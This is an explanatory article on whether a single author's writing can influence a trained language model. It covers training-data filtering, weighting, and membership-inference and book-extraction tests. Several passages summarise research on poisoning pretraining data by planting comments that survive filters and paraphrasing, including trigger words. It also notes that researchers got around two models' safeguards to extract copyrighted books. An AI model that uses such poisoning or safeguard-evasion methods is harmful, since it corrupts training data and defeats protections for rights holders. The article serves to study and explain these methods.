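# Whether one author's writing can measurably shape a trained language model

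## What it means for an author to shape a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model gets its abilities from training on trillions of words of mostly human writing, much of it from public web pages. Anyone who publishes online may therefore be contributing to a future model, and since 2024 a few well-known bloggers and columnists have begun to write with that in mind. Some hope to pass on what they know, while others want future models to share their opinions or even take on some of their personality.

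Whether one writer can do any of this depends on how training works, and also on what would count as having done it.

### How developers make a language model

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token can be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and is on average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that could come next.

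During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. Over trillions of repetitions, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and styles of argument, since all of these help with prediction. An author's page contributes small changes to the weights, mixed in with the changes from every other page, and is not stored as a file in the model.

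Developers train language models in stages. Most companies disclose little about theirs, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, gives the size of each. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used only 100 billion, which the developers chose to strengthen skills such as mathematics, code and reasoning. A further 50 to 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. Midtraining usually takes place while the learning rate falls, and it can affect the model more than its small size suggests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, attributes significant gains on many benchmarks to a specialised data mix used at this stage.

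After pretraining, the model can continue a text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and preference data (judgements about which of two answers is better), and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly. Post-training also does much to determine the model's persona, which is the character it displays by default, including its values and manner. Developers choose the target in post-training, whereas in pretraining the target is whatever people happened to write.

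Take, as a running example, an author who has published one million words. That is ten substantial books, or a thousand-word post every day for nearly three years, and it comes to about 1.3 million tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, a round figure about two and a half times the Olmo 3 pretraining run, and that the corpus contains everything the author wrote exactly once. The author's share is then

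1.3 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.000000087,

or about 9 parts in 100 million. In a library of 11.5 million equally thick volumes, the author would have written one. If the same 1.3 million tokens went into a midtraining set of 100 billion, they would make up about 13 parts in a million, a share 150 times as large.

### Shaping as a counterfactual effect

An author has shaped a model if the model would have behaved differently without the author's text. To make that exact, pick some measurable behaviour B, such as the share of answers to a certain question that take the author's view. Train the model on the full corpus and measure B. Then train it again on the same corpus minus the author's text, and measure B again. The counterfactual effect is the difference:

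effect = average B with the text − average B without it.

The averages are over repeated training runs, because two runs on identical data can end with different weights if their starting weights or data order differ.

People often credit an author with shaping a model without comparing it to one trained without the author's work. A model that repeats an author's favourite thesis may have learned it from many other writers. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in research on memorisation. Most existing criteria rise with the number of times a text occurs in the training set, so they mainly catch familiar phrases and public knowledge. The paper instead measures how a model's predictions change when a particular document is left out of training. Measuring an author's influence requires the same test, applied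 to more than memorisation. Repeating a frontier training run to test one author's influence is impractical, so researchers run the comparison on smaller models or estimate the result without retraining.

"Without the author's text" can also mean either that the author's own words are removed from the corpus or that the author never published them. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, points out that models are trained on blog posts, but on far more text by other people discussing them. His example is "glue work", a term that Tanya Reilly's talk *Being Glue* popularised for the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Goedecke reports that GPT-5 immediately uses the term when asked about coordination work. It would quite possibly still do so if only Reilly's own words were deleted from the corpus, since engineers have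 repeated the phrase for years. But if she had never given the talk, the term might hardly exist. The effect of an author's pages can therefore be close to zero even when the effect of the author's having published at all is large, and a claim of influence should specify which effect it means.

### Six kinds of influence

"Shaping" covers at least six different outcomes, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. A stronger outcome doesn't always require the weaker ones. For example, a term can reach a model through other people's pages even if the page that coined it never entered the corpus.

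| Influence | What the author has caused | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the corpus | The training data include at least one copy of the text | A search finds the text in a published corpus; for a secret one, membership inference (a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data) gives a positive result |
| Verbatim recall | The model can reproduce passages word for word | Given the opening of a rarely quoted passage, and no web access, the model continues it exactly |
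| Knowledge of facts | The model has learned something the author reported | It correctly answers questions, in many different wordings, on a matter that only the author had written about |
| Fluency in the author's concepts | The model can work with the author's terms and distinctions | It applies a term correctly to a case the author never discussed, or brings it up unasked where it fits |
| Changed beliefs | The model takes the author's side on a disputed matter | It asserts the view as true, and reasons from it, more often than a comparison model does, with no mention of the author in the prompt |
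| Changed persona | The model's default character has moved towards the author's values or manner | The shift appears in ordinary conversations on subjects the author never touched |

"Belief" here is shorthand for a stable pattern in what a model asserts and relies on. It implies nothing about an inner life.

Many claims of influence confuse what a model can do on request with what it does by default. *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything*, a 2026 essay, illustrates the difference with Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the financial industry as patio11 and has remarked that models are getting really good at imitating his advice. A man who needs help with a letter to his bank and has never heard of McKenzie benefits from that training only if the model uses the skill without being given the name. By the table's standard, a good imitation on request shows fluency. Better letters for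 people like this man would be evidence that the fluency had reached the model's ordinary behaviour.

The same distinction applies to the more striking claims of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about AI for many years. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern says that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style, and that a "Gwern" mentor persona apparently surfaces when a conversation turns to what language models are. He reports the view of Janus, a pseudonymous observer of model behaviour, that this persona comes from Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. Even if that is right, a character that appears in special circumstances is very different from the model's default persona, and the evidence is anecdotal.

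Text about a person could also shape a model. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* of August 2024, Gwern says that all current models mistreat the journalist Kevin Roose because of his published exchange with Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. This would be a changed belief about one man. Researchers could check it fairly easily by asking the same models the same questions about Roose and a comparable journalist, with web search off, and counting the hostile answers. The interview includes no such count.

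### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat an author's words without having learned them in training. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. This is called retrieval, and it does not change the model's weights.

In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tells Kendra Pierre-Louis about an experiment he ran in early 2026. He posted an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He cited a South Dakota contest that never happened and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. A day is too short for a company to gather a new corpus, train a model on it and release the result, so the products must have looked the page up.

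Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article ranking herself first, but it did not displace Germain. He guesses that more pages supported his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. A result that depends on retrieval can change as soon as the search results do, while an effect of training lasts as long as the weights remain in use, even if the page goes offline.

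In principle, a tester can easily distinguish what a model learned in training from what it found through web search by switching off search and asking again, or by asking a model whose training data ended before the page existed. An author's website can also admit OpenAI's search crawler while refusing its separate training crawler, according to Search Engine World, a trade site. But PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* quotes OpenAI as saying that, where a site allows both, it may use a single crawl for both purposes.

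### The case for writing for models, and the doubts

Gwern argued for writing to language models in August 2024. He wrote that people who stay silent online erase their values and preferences from the future, by which he meant from these models. He said he would pay to guarantee his website a place in training corpora. In an interview, he compared writing to voting, since text is one of the few things that influence a model. He considers it urgent to write now because developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. He guesses that an idea that gets in early might be copied into every later generation.

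The economist Tyler Cowen reposted part of that argument the same month, in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), and made a more worldly case the following January. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025), he says that he already uses language models at least ten times as much as Google. He expects more people to do the same, so persuading a model "even a smidgen" extends a writer's reach. He also suggests being nice to the models and recognising their importance, in case this makes them more likely to pass on one's ideas, though he admits that this is conjecture. He sees a kind of intellectual immortality in influencing models, because a writer's great-grandchildren could ask one what their ancestor thought.

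Goedecke wants less than either of them. He writes to spread a handful of ideas about software work and does not mind whether people read them on his site or in a chatbot's answer. He has published a great deal to get those ideas into the training data early, and he advises others to write more and keep it outside paywalls. He thinks flattery is as useless as being nice to Google in the hope of a better ranking. In his view, a text's influence depends on how much of the training data it makes up and how well it fits the model's overall personality. He thinks trying to change that personality through blog posts is pointless, because either it cannot work or AI companies will take control of the process themselves.

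Scott Alexander raises the most developed doubts in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He grants that his writing does good when a chatbot refers a curious person to one of his old posts, though he expects models to write equally good summaries themselves within a few years. He sees a bigger problem with trying to persuade models, for example by writing a good argument for atheism. He thinks companies will train models to be neutral on religion, and that even if they ignored the subject, their other training would shift the models' religious opinions. If post-training somehow didn't settle the matter, a model that averaged everything in its corpus would give his essay almost no weight. A model far more intelligent than any human that reasoned through the question itself would get well beyond anything the essay could add. Writing for AI has to work somewhere between those extremes,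 and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would put a model there.

These are good objections, but some apply more widely than others. The one about post-training applies to beliefs and persona. Companies have strong reasons to control what a model says about God and hardly any to remove a useful term for coordination work. Gwern accepts part of this objection. In his later essay on technique, *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, he warns against text that tries to manipulate models, partly because post-training may instil a persona too strong for stray documents to override. Experiments can measure how much of an implanted value survives post-training.

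An author's share of the training text can be much larger on a narrow subject than across the whole corpus. The author in the running example wrote nine parts in 100 million of the corpus, but most of that corpus has no bearing on any given question. If the author has spent a career on a subject that accounts for only 13 million tokens, a tenth of the training text about it is the author's. Gwern notes that his essay on technique is probably a nontrivial percentage of everything online about its exact topic. Atheism is close to the worst case Alexander could have picked, because people have been arguing about it for millennia.

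A superintelligence that reasons better than human writers could presumably find a better argument than any essayist, but it couldn't use reasoning to recover an event that nobody recorded. This is roughly why Gwern now concentrates on preferences, judgements and personal detail. It gives writers reason to hope they can inform a future model, but much less reason to hope they can persuade one, since a model can represent a writer's values accurately and still give them no weight.

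People still disagree about whether an author's influence on models will compound or be diluted over time. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Dan Kagan-Kans's October 2025 essay in The American Scholar, describes both possibilities. An idea in today's corpus might grow stronger with each training run, as Gwern suspects, or it might fade as models come to depend less on human text. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher whom Kagan-Kans interviewed, said that the human influence left in the second case feels "rather uninspiring". Neither Kagan-Kans nor Scholl offers a measurement. The answer may well differ for facts and values, because later models can copy facts intact from earlier ones, while each developer sets values afresh in post-training.

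## How much of an author's writing reaches the training data, and with what weight

The running example assumed that the training corpus contained everything the author wrote exactly once. But developers throw away most of the text they collect from the web, then show the model some of the remaining pages several times and others never. Dolma 3, the dataset for Olmo 3, is a good example of this process because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI published the data, the code and the number of documents left after each step.

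### From web page to usable text

Most open datasets begin with Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages downloaded by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. *Olmo 3* reports getting 252.6 billion documents from 104 of the archive's releases, running from 2013 to the end of 2024. That total counts a page again each time the crawler returned to it. A post that stays online for years therefore has many chances to enter the archive, but the crawler may never find a page that nobody links to.

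Website owners can also keep crawlers out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) mentions three common means: a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away; limits on how fast one visitor may load pages; and legal agreements. The Allen Institute's crawler, which gathered academic PDFs for Dolma 3, obeys robots.txt and doesn't bypass paywalls. On a hosted platform or a magazine's site, somebody other than the author usually decides whether to block crawlers, and may also sell the text. A page closed to crawlers can therefore still reach a model through a contract. For example, the training data described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) includes commercially licensed sources.

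The next program extracts plain text from the page's code and discards menus, footers and other clutter. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the page's JavaScript, so anything a script loads afterwards is missing. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because scripts fill those slots later. If a blog loads its posts by script, the posts would be missing for the same reason.

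Simple rules then removed about 85% of the Dolma 3 documents. The length limits alone removed 40%, rules about symbols and letters another 22%, and rules against repetition within a page 13%. Others removed text in languages other than English and documents with fewer than five sentences. Most of these rules are unlikely to remove a thousand-word English essay, but they could remove much of the work of someone who publishes one-line remarks, link lists or pages of formulas.

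That left 38.7 billion documents. Deduplication first removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the total. It then removed near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled version. A last pass cut repeats of passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) from inside documents. The pool now held 9.7 billion documents.

An author who posts the same essay on five sites therefore has one copy in the training data. Deduplication may also remove long verbatim quotations from other people's pages, but it keeps what those people wrote about them. The Olmo developers acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that deduplication discards this information. Other teams are less thorough. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open model whose developers combined two filtered versions of Common Crawl without removing the overlap, so a page that passed both filters can appear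 twice.

### What counts as quality

Dolma 3's developers next gave every document a quality score. They used fastText, a small classifier that works from words and short word sequences and needs little computing power, and trained it to separate good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples included ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, along with several sets of chatbot conversations and answers to instructions. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles a helpful explanation, not whether it is true or whether its author was the first to think of something. Clear explanatory essays probably score well, but poetry, satire and diaries may not.

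The developers also sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked each page only within its topic. An essay on religion is compared with other pages about religion, which partly protects subjects where the writing is nothing like a chatbot's answer about chemistry.

Developers filter text by different standards. *OPEN-1B* requires documents from one of its web sources to reach a minimum score for educational value, and about a quarter do. *FLUX* (2026) compares two filtering pipelines on the same Common Crawl release and reports 50 billion usable tokens from one and 40 billion from the other. An author's writing may well be in one developer's corpus even if another developer's filter rejects it.

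Filters for personal information could be a problem for writers who follow Gwern's advice to record personal detail. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of this Korean model mask such information in the text they collect themselves. The Olmo developers removed PDFs containing personal information, but made exceptions for types of document meant for publication. A published memoir should therefore survive Olmo's policy better than A.X K2's.

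### An estimate from reader comments

Graf and colleagues wanted to know how easily an outsider could get text into a corpus by commenting on other people's websites. They simulated this to avoid spamming real sites. They took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025, looked for comment sections, replaced the comments they found with short texts of their own, and ran the pages through an extraction program and Dolma 3's filters. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted texts, 71.9% survived extraction, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Overall that gives

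0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The 5.5% is the product of three pass rates: 28.8% for the rules, 40.4% for the language filter and 47.1% for the quality score. The wording of the comments made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and repeated attempts to improve the planted texts with GPT-4.1 did not significantly raise their survival rate. Since the filters score whole pages, a comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it.

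Graf and colleagues, who also trained small models on such comments, point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3's pool. But this compares numbers of documents, and the average Wikipedia document in the pool has more than ten times as many words as their average planted text (about 550 tokens, compared with 37.5 words).

An author's own page is a different case, because the author doesn't need to find a site that accepts comments. The first factor drops out, and the other two leave

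0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 4%.

Even this figure is too low for most essayists. The language filter accounts for much of the loss, and an English essay will nearly always pass it. Extraction should also keep a page's main text more reliably than the comments underneath. If both rates are close to 100%, the overall rate is 28.8% × 47.1%, or about 14%. That is an average over all kinds of pages with comment sections, and it assumes that English pages do no better than others on the rules and the quality score. A competent essayist's work presumably gets through at a higher rate, though we can't tell from these data how much higher.

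The estimate also covers only pages that Common Crawl had already collected. For a new blog with few links, getting collected may be the hardest step. Graf and colleagues add that they tested only one set of filters and that the big AI companies' own crawlers may behave differently.

### How often the model reads what is left

Once a text is in the pool, its influence depends on how often the model reads it. Developers divide the pool into sources and decide what share of the training each one gets. The number of times the model reads a source from start to finish, its number of passes, is then

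passes = share of training tokens × total training tokens ÷ size of the source in tokens.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses the same rule in its experiments. If a small source has fewer tokens than its share of the training mix requires, the experimenters repeat it until there are enough. A source is upweighted when it gets more passes than its share of the collected text would imply.

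GPT-3 is the classic example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, lists Wikipedia as 3 billion tokens and 3% of a training run of 300 billion:

0.03 × 300 billion ÷ 3 billion = 3 passes.

The paper's own figure is 3.4, presumably because it rounds the inputs. Filtered Common Crawl pages got 0.44 passes, so a sentence in Wikipedia had nearly eight times the weight of a sentence on an ordinary web page.

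Many people assume that this is still the case. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, who study a group of volunteers adding animal-welfare material to Wikipedia, say that most major training corpora give it extra weight. Dolma 3's pretraining mix does not. Dividing the tokens used by the tokens available gives the passes for each source:

| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available | Tokens used in pretraining | Passes |
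|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Scientific papers with their LaTeX code | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

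Training made less than one full pass over Wikipedia and left out over a third of its documents. The Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023, so it lacks later edits, although the web pages run to December 2024. The Olmo developers say that small but valuable sources are better kept for midtraining, and their midtraining data include 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model generated from Wikipedia passages.

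By contrast, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives better sources more weight and, for the last 6% of pretraining, uses mainly high-quality ones such as Wikipedia. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), that switch comes after about 75% of pretraining. So whether Wikipedia gets extra weight depends on the developer and the stage of training, and the GPT-3 figure is a poor guide to a current model.

Web pages got an average of 0.55 passes, but the number varied widely from page to page. Within each topic, the Olmo developers discarded the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeated the best, up to seven times for the top 5%. One blog post can therefore be left out while another on the same blog is used seven times. The developers capped repetition because further copies of the same text soon stop helping.

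Topic also affects how much weight a text gets. To choose the balance of topics, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicted benchmark results from the mixture. The mixture they chose greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. Because of what the benchmarks test, a good essay about programming has an advantage over an equally good essay on most other subjects.

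None of this is universal. *OPEN-1B* uses all its sources at the same rate. Droste and colleagues publish the number of passes for each source, including zero for some that they collected but didn't use. They also complain that most developers who release a model disclose little more than the total number of tokens, so an author has to guess how much weight their writing received.

Two book collections together made up 16% of GPT-3's training, which went through one of them 1.9 times and covered less than half of the other. Dolma 3 has no category for ordinary published books, while *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists books among its model's training data sources. An author whose best work is in print can't assume that any particular model was trained on it.

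Forum posts reach the training data by several routes. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) includes Reddit in a category of additional web data. In Dolma 3's pretraining mix, forum pages come only through the general crawl, where the ELI5 examples in the quality classifier probably help them. Its midtraining mix has 5.9 billion tokens derived from Reddit, more than twice what Wikipedia contributed to pretraining. These tokens are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini generated from posts and comments in academically relevant forums, so the model doesn't see the original posts at this stage.

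### What survives when a machine rewrites the text

That kind of rewriting is now common and can replace an author's words on a huge scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that a data company, DatologyAI, used models to rephrase existing text into about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, more than Dolma 3's entire pretraining mix. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model rephrasing Korean web pages, prompted sometimes for the style of Wikipedia and sometimes for questions and answers.

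Graf and colleagues planted texts in documents that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. When the planted text claimed that one company or product was better than a rival, the claim survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in about 1%, and a meaningless trigger word survived in about 7%.

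So an author's opinions have a fair chance of surviving a rewrite, but a distinctive prose style has very little. A paraphrasing model might keep a coined term that the sentence depends on, or replace it with plainer words, and the result for a meaningless string doesn't show which. The opinions in the test were blunt, for instance that Citroën is the better brand for rough roads. An argument that builds over several pages might do worse, since the model paraphrased one paragraph at a time.

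### The running author in three places

Leaving rewriting aside, the steps combine into one estimate:

tokens read = tokens written × share collected × share that survives extraction and filtering × passes.

Suppose the developer with the 15-trillion-token run uses Dolma 3's recipe on a proportionally larger pool, so the number of passes over each document stays the same. The author's million words (1.3 million tokens) could be on a personal blog or on a well-linked public forum, where half of them are comments. Nobody has a million words of their own on Wikipedia, so the figure there is assumed to be 20,000 words that other editors have kept. The assumed 60% survival rate for the rules and language filter is about twice what Graf and colleagues found for the rules alone, because this author writes long posts in English.

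| | Personal blog | Public forum | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1.3 million | 1.3 million, half in comments (assumed) | 26,000 (assumed) |
| Collected | 80% (assumed) | 95% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Survives extraction | 100% (assumed) | 100% of posts (assumed), 71.9% of comments | 100% (assumed) |
| Passes the rules and language filter | 60% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
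| Tokens in the pool | 620,000 | 640,000 | 26,000 |
| Tokens read at average weight | 350,000 (0.55 passes) | 350,000 (0.55 passes) | 18,000 (0.68 passes) |
| Tokens read at a high weight | 4.4 million (7 passes) | 4.5 million (7 passes) | 88,000 (3.4 passes, as in GPT-3) |

At average weight, the blog supplies about 2 parts in 100 million of the training text, rather than the 9 assumed in the running example. The figure would be about 29 if every post were in the top 5% for its topic, and zero if every post were in the bottom 40%. The quality score therefore matters far more than anything the author could do to attract crawlers. Raising the collected share from 80% to 100% increases the total by a quarter, while moving every post from average weight to the top 5% multiplies it by more than twelve.

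The forum does hardly any better by this count. Links help a crawler find the author's posts, but Dolma 3's quality classifier scores only the text, and comments are easier to lose in extraction. A forum's advantage is that other people restate the author's claims, argue with them and apply them to new cases. Because they use their own words, deduplication doesn't remove their replies. The table doesn't count these replies, which an author on a little-read blog wouldn't get.

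Wikipedia is the most reliable route into the training data, since developers usually download it whole, but an author can add very little text to it. The campaign that Brazilek and colleagues study was the work of a group, and it consists of 125 edits to 115 articles. Even if Wikipedia were weighted as it was for GPT-3, the author's 20,000 words would supply only about a quarter as many tokens as the blog does at average weight. Wikipedia's rules also exclude original arguments, so it suits an author who wants to pass on a fact that already has a published source.

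## Testing whether an author's texts were trained on

An author can test whether a particular model was trained on their texts rather than rely on estimates. The table lists five tests, roughly in order of effort. Anyone can try the first two in an afternoon, but the last has to begin before the author publishes.

| Test | What the author needs | How it can give a false positive | What a sound positive shows |
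|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | A published training corpus | Somebody else quoted the passage | The passage was available for training |
| Verbatim continuation | A chatbot, with web search off | The passage is short, predictable or widely quoted | The developer trained the model on that passage, from some page or other |
| Membership inference on one text | The probability the model gives each token | The text is easy to predict, or its subject is familiar | Very little by itself |
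| Dataset inference on many texts | The same probabilities, and similar texts that the developer cannot have collected | The two sets differ in date, subject or polish | At least part of the collection was probably in the training data |
| Randomised marks | The same probabilities, and a mark placed before publication | Chance, at a rate the author can calculate | The developer trained the model on a page with the mark |

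### Searching an open corpus

Few developers publish their training data, but when they do, an author can search it for their own texts. The search system Infini-gram uses a sorted index of every position in a corpus to find an exact phrase among trillions of tokens, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends Infini-gram to find training passages that share wording with a model's answer.

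Short phrases match by accident, so the author should search for long ones. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that were new to OLMo 2, the model before Olmo 3. They searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and had to discard 156 candidates.

An exact search misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of seven tokens but fell behind a rival method beyond 15, because each renamed variable interrupted the match. An essay that a developer's model has rephrased would be just as hard to find.

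A match in the data pool also shows only that the passage was available for training. Developers don't train on everything in the pool, so if the pool and the final training mix are both public, an author should search the mix.

### Asking the model to continue a passage

With a closed model, the author can supply the start of a passage and ask for the rest. Researchers usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and count a success only if it reproduces the next 50 tokens (about 38 words) exactly.

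A success is strong evidence because the model could have continued in so many other ways. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, put the false-positive rate at roughly

number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations.

If there were just two equally plausible choices at each of the 50 tokens, there would be 2⁵⁰ continuations, or about a thousand trillion. An author who tried a thousand prompts would then have about one chance in a trillion of a false match. But the passage has to be unpredictable, because a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" without having trained on that passage. A good summary is also weak evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's summary of their book, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could produce one from the book's Wikipedia page.

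In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words, asked repeatedly for more, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, though they had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 first. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

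These figures are weak evidence about the average author, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found highly memorised in another model. Even so, they recovered 10% or less in most of their experiments. Extraction failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, although it is in Books3, a common training dataset. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most models had not memorised most books. However, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce *Harry Potter* almost entirely from the first few words.

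A blog post that appeared only once in a model's training data would almost certainly fail this test, so a failure doesn't show that the post was left out of the data. A text may fail even if the model has memorised it. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 never got past a book's first chapter because it refused to continue, but it sometimes complied with the same request later.

### Membership inference on a single text

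Membership inference looks for a fainter trace than recall. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought the idea to machine learning by showing that models can behave recognisably differently on the data they were trained on. For language models, the simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

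loss = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each. If a typical token gets a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0. Training lowers the loss on whatever the model reads, so the tester guesses that a text was in the corpus if its loss is below some threshold.

Loss varies far more between texts than it changes when a model trains on a text once. A standard legal notice has a lower loss in a model that was not trained on it than a strange poem has in a model that was. A better test subtracts the text's loss in a reference model, ideally one that is identical except that it was not trained on the text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the test with and without a reference model and notes that most earlier tests use token probabilities in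 similar ways.

Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of training a model on a document once. They reran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, using the same data in the same order except for some documents of their own. They paired these documents by source, length and difficulty, and included one of each pair at random. As a reference, they used the official model, which had been trained on neither document. In the 4,832 pairs where both documents were new to the model and one was included once, training on that document lowered its loss by an average of 0.022, enough to raise a token's probability from 5% to 5.1%.

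Researchers score these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Banaei and colleagues got 0.767 using the official model as a reference, while tests with no reference model scored within 0.07 of random guessing. When they set the threshold to falsely flag 1% of documents outside the training data, the reference test caught only 3.8% of the training documents.

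At those rates, if a developer trained a model on 100 of an author's 1,000 posts, the test would flag about four of the 100 and nine of the other 900, so most of its positives would be wrong. Even that result depends on a near-perfect reference model, which nobody outside the developer could have for a closed model.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known tests, which compares the suspect model with 128 reference models. For models trained once on each text, with about 20 tokens of training text per weight (a standard ratio), the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest, which had a billion weights. The AUC was 0.753 for a small model trained on much less text than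 that ratio calls for. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently identified as part of one model's training data, 287 were not in it. For many other texts, the test's result could reverse depending on the order of the training data.

Training on a text repeatedly makes it easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model twice over half the data instead of once over all of it, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and detected most of them, at a 1% false-positive rate, once the model had trained on them between four and eight times. A post in the top 5% for its topic, which Dolma 3's developers would repeat seven times, might therefore be detectable, but most posts wouldn't be.

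Tests work better on fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, identified 14.0% of training texts with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But developers choose those datasets selectively, so they are unlikely to include a stranger's blog.

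### How mismatched texts produce false positives

Some early results looked much better than this. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) cite two 2023 tests with AUCs of 0.86 on OpenLLaMA and 0.88 on GPT-3. They ran the same two tests on a new model whose training books they had chosen at random, and got 0.513 and 0.524. They attribute the lower scores to the new model memorising less, because it was small for the amount of data it was trained on.

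That may be part of it, but the original comparisons were also flawed because they took suspected training texts from before a model's cutoff date and control texts from after it. An article about the Chinese balloon over North America in February 2023 will be hard to predict for a model whose data end in 2022, whatever else that model was trained on. According to Banaei and colleagues, a classifier that didn't use the language model at all could beat the published tests on several such benchmarks, presumably because it was sorting old articles from new ones.

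Tests lose most of their success when researchers remove the date gap. Hayes and colleagues summarise the results of *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) as often barely better than random guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that the Pythia models had been trained on before a given point with texts scheduled for later in training. Only the random order separates the two groups, so a date gap can't help, and current tests again had limited success.

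A difference in subject can mislead in the same way. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on some arXiv papers also lowered the loss on other arXiv papers by 0.042. Training on a paper itself lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. An author who compares their essays on software management with somebody else's essays on gardening may detect only that the model was trained on other writing about software management.

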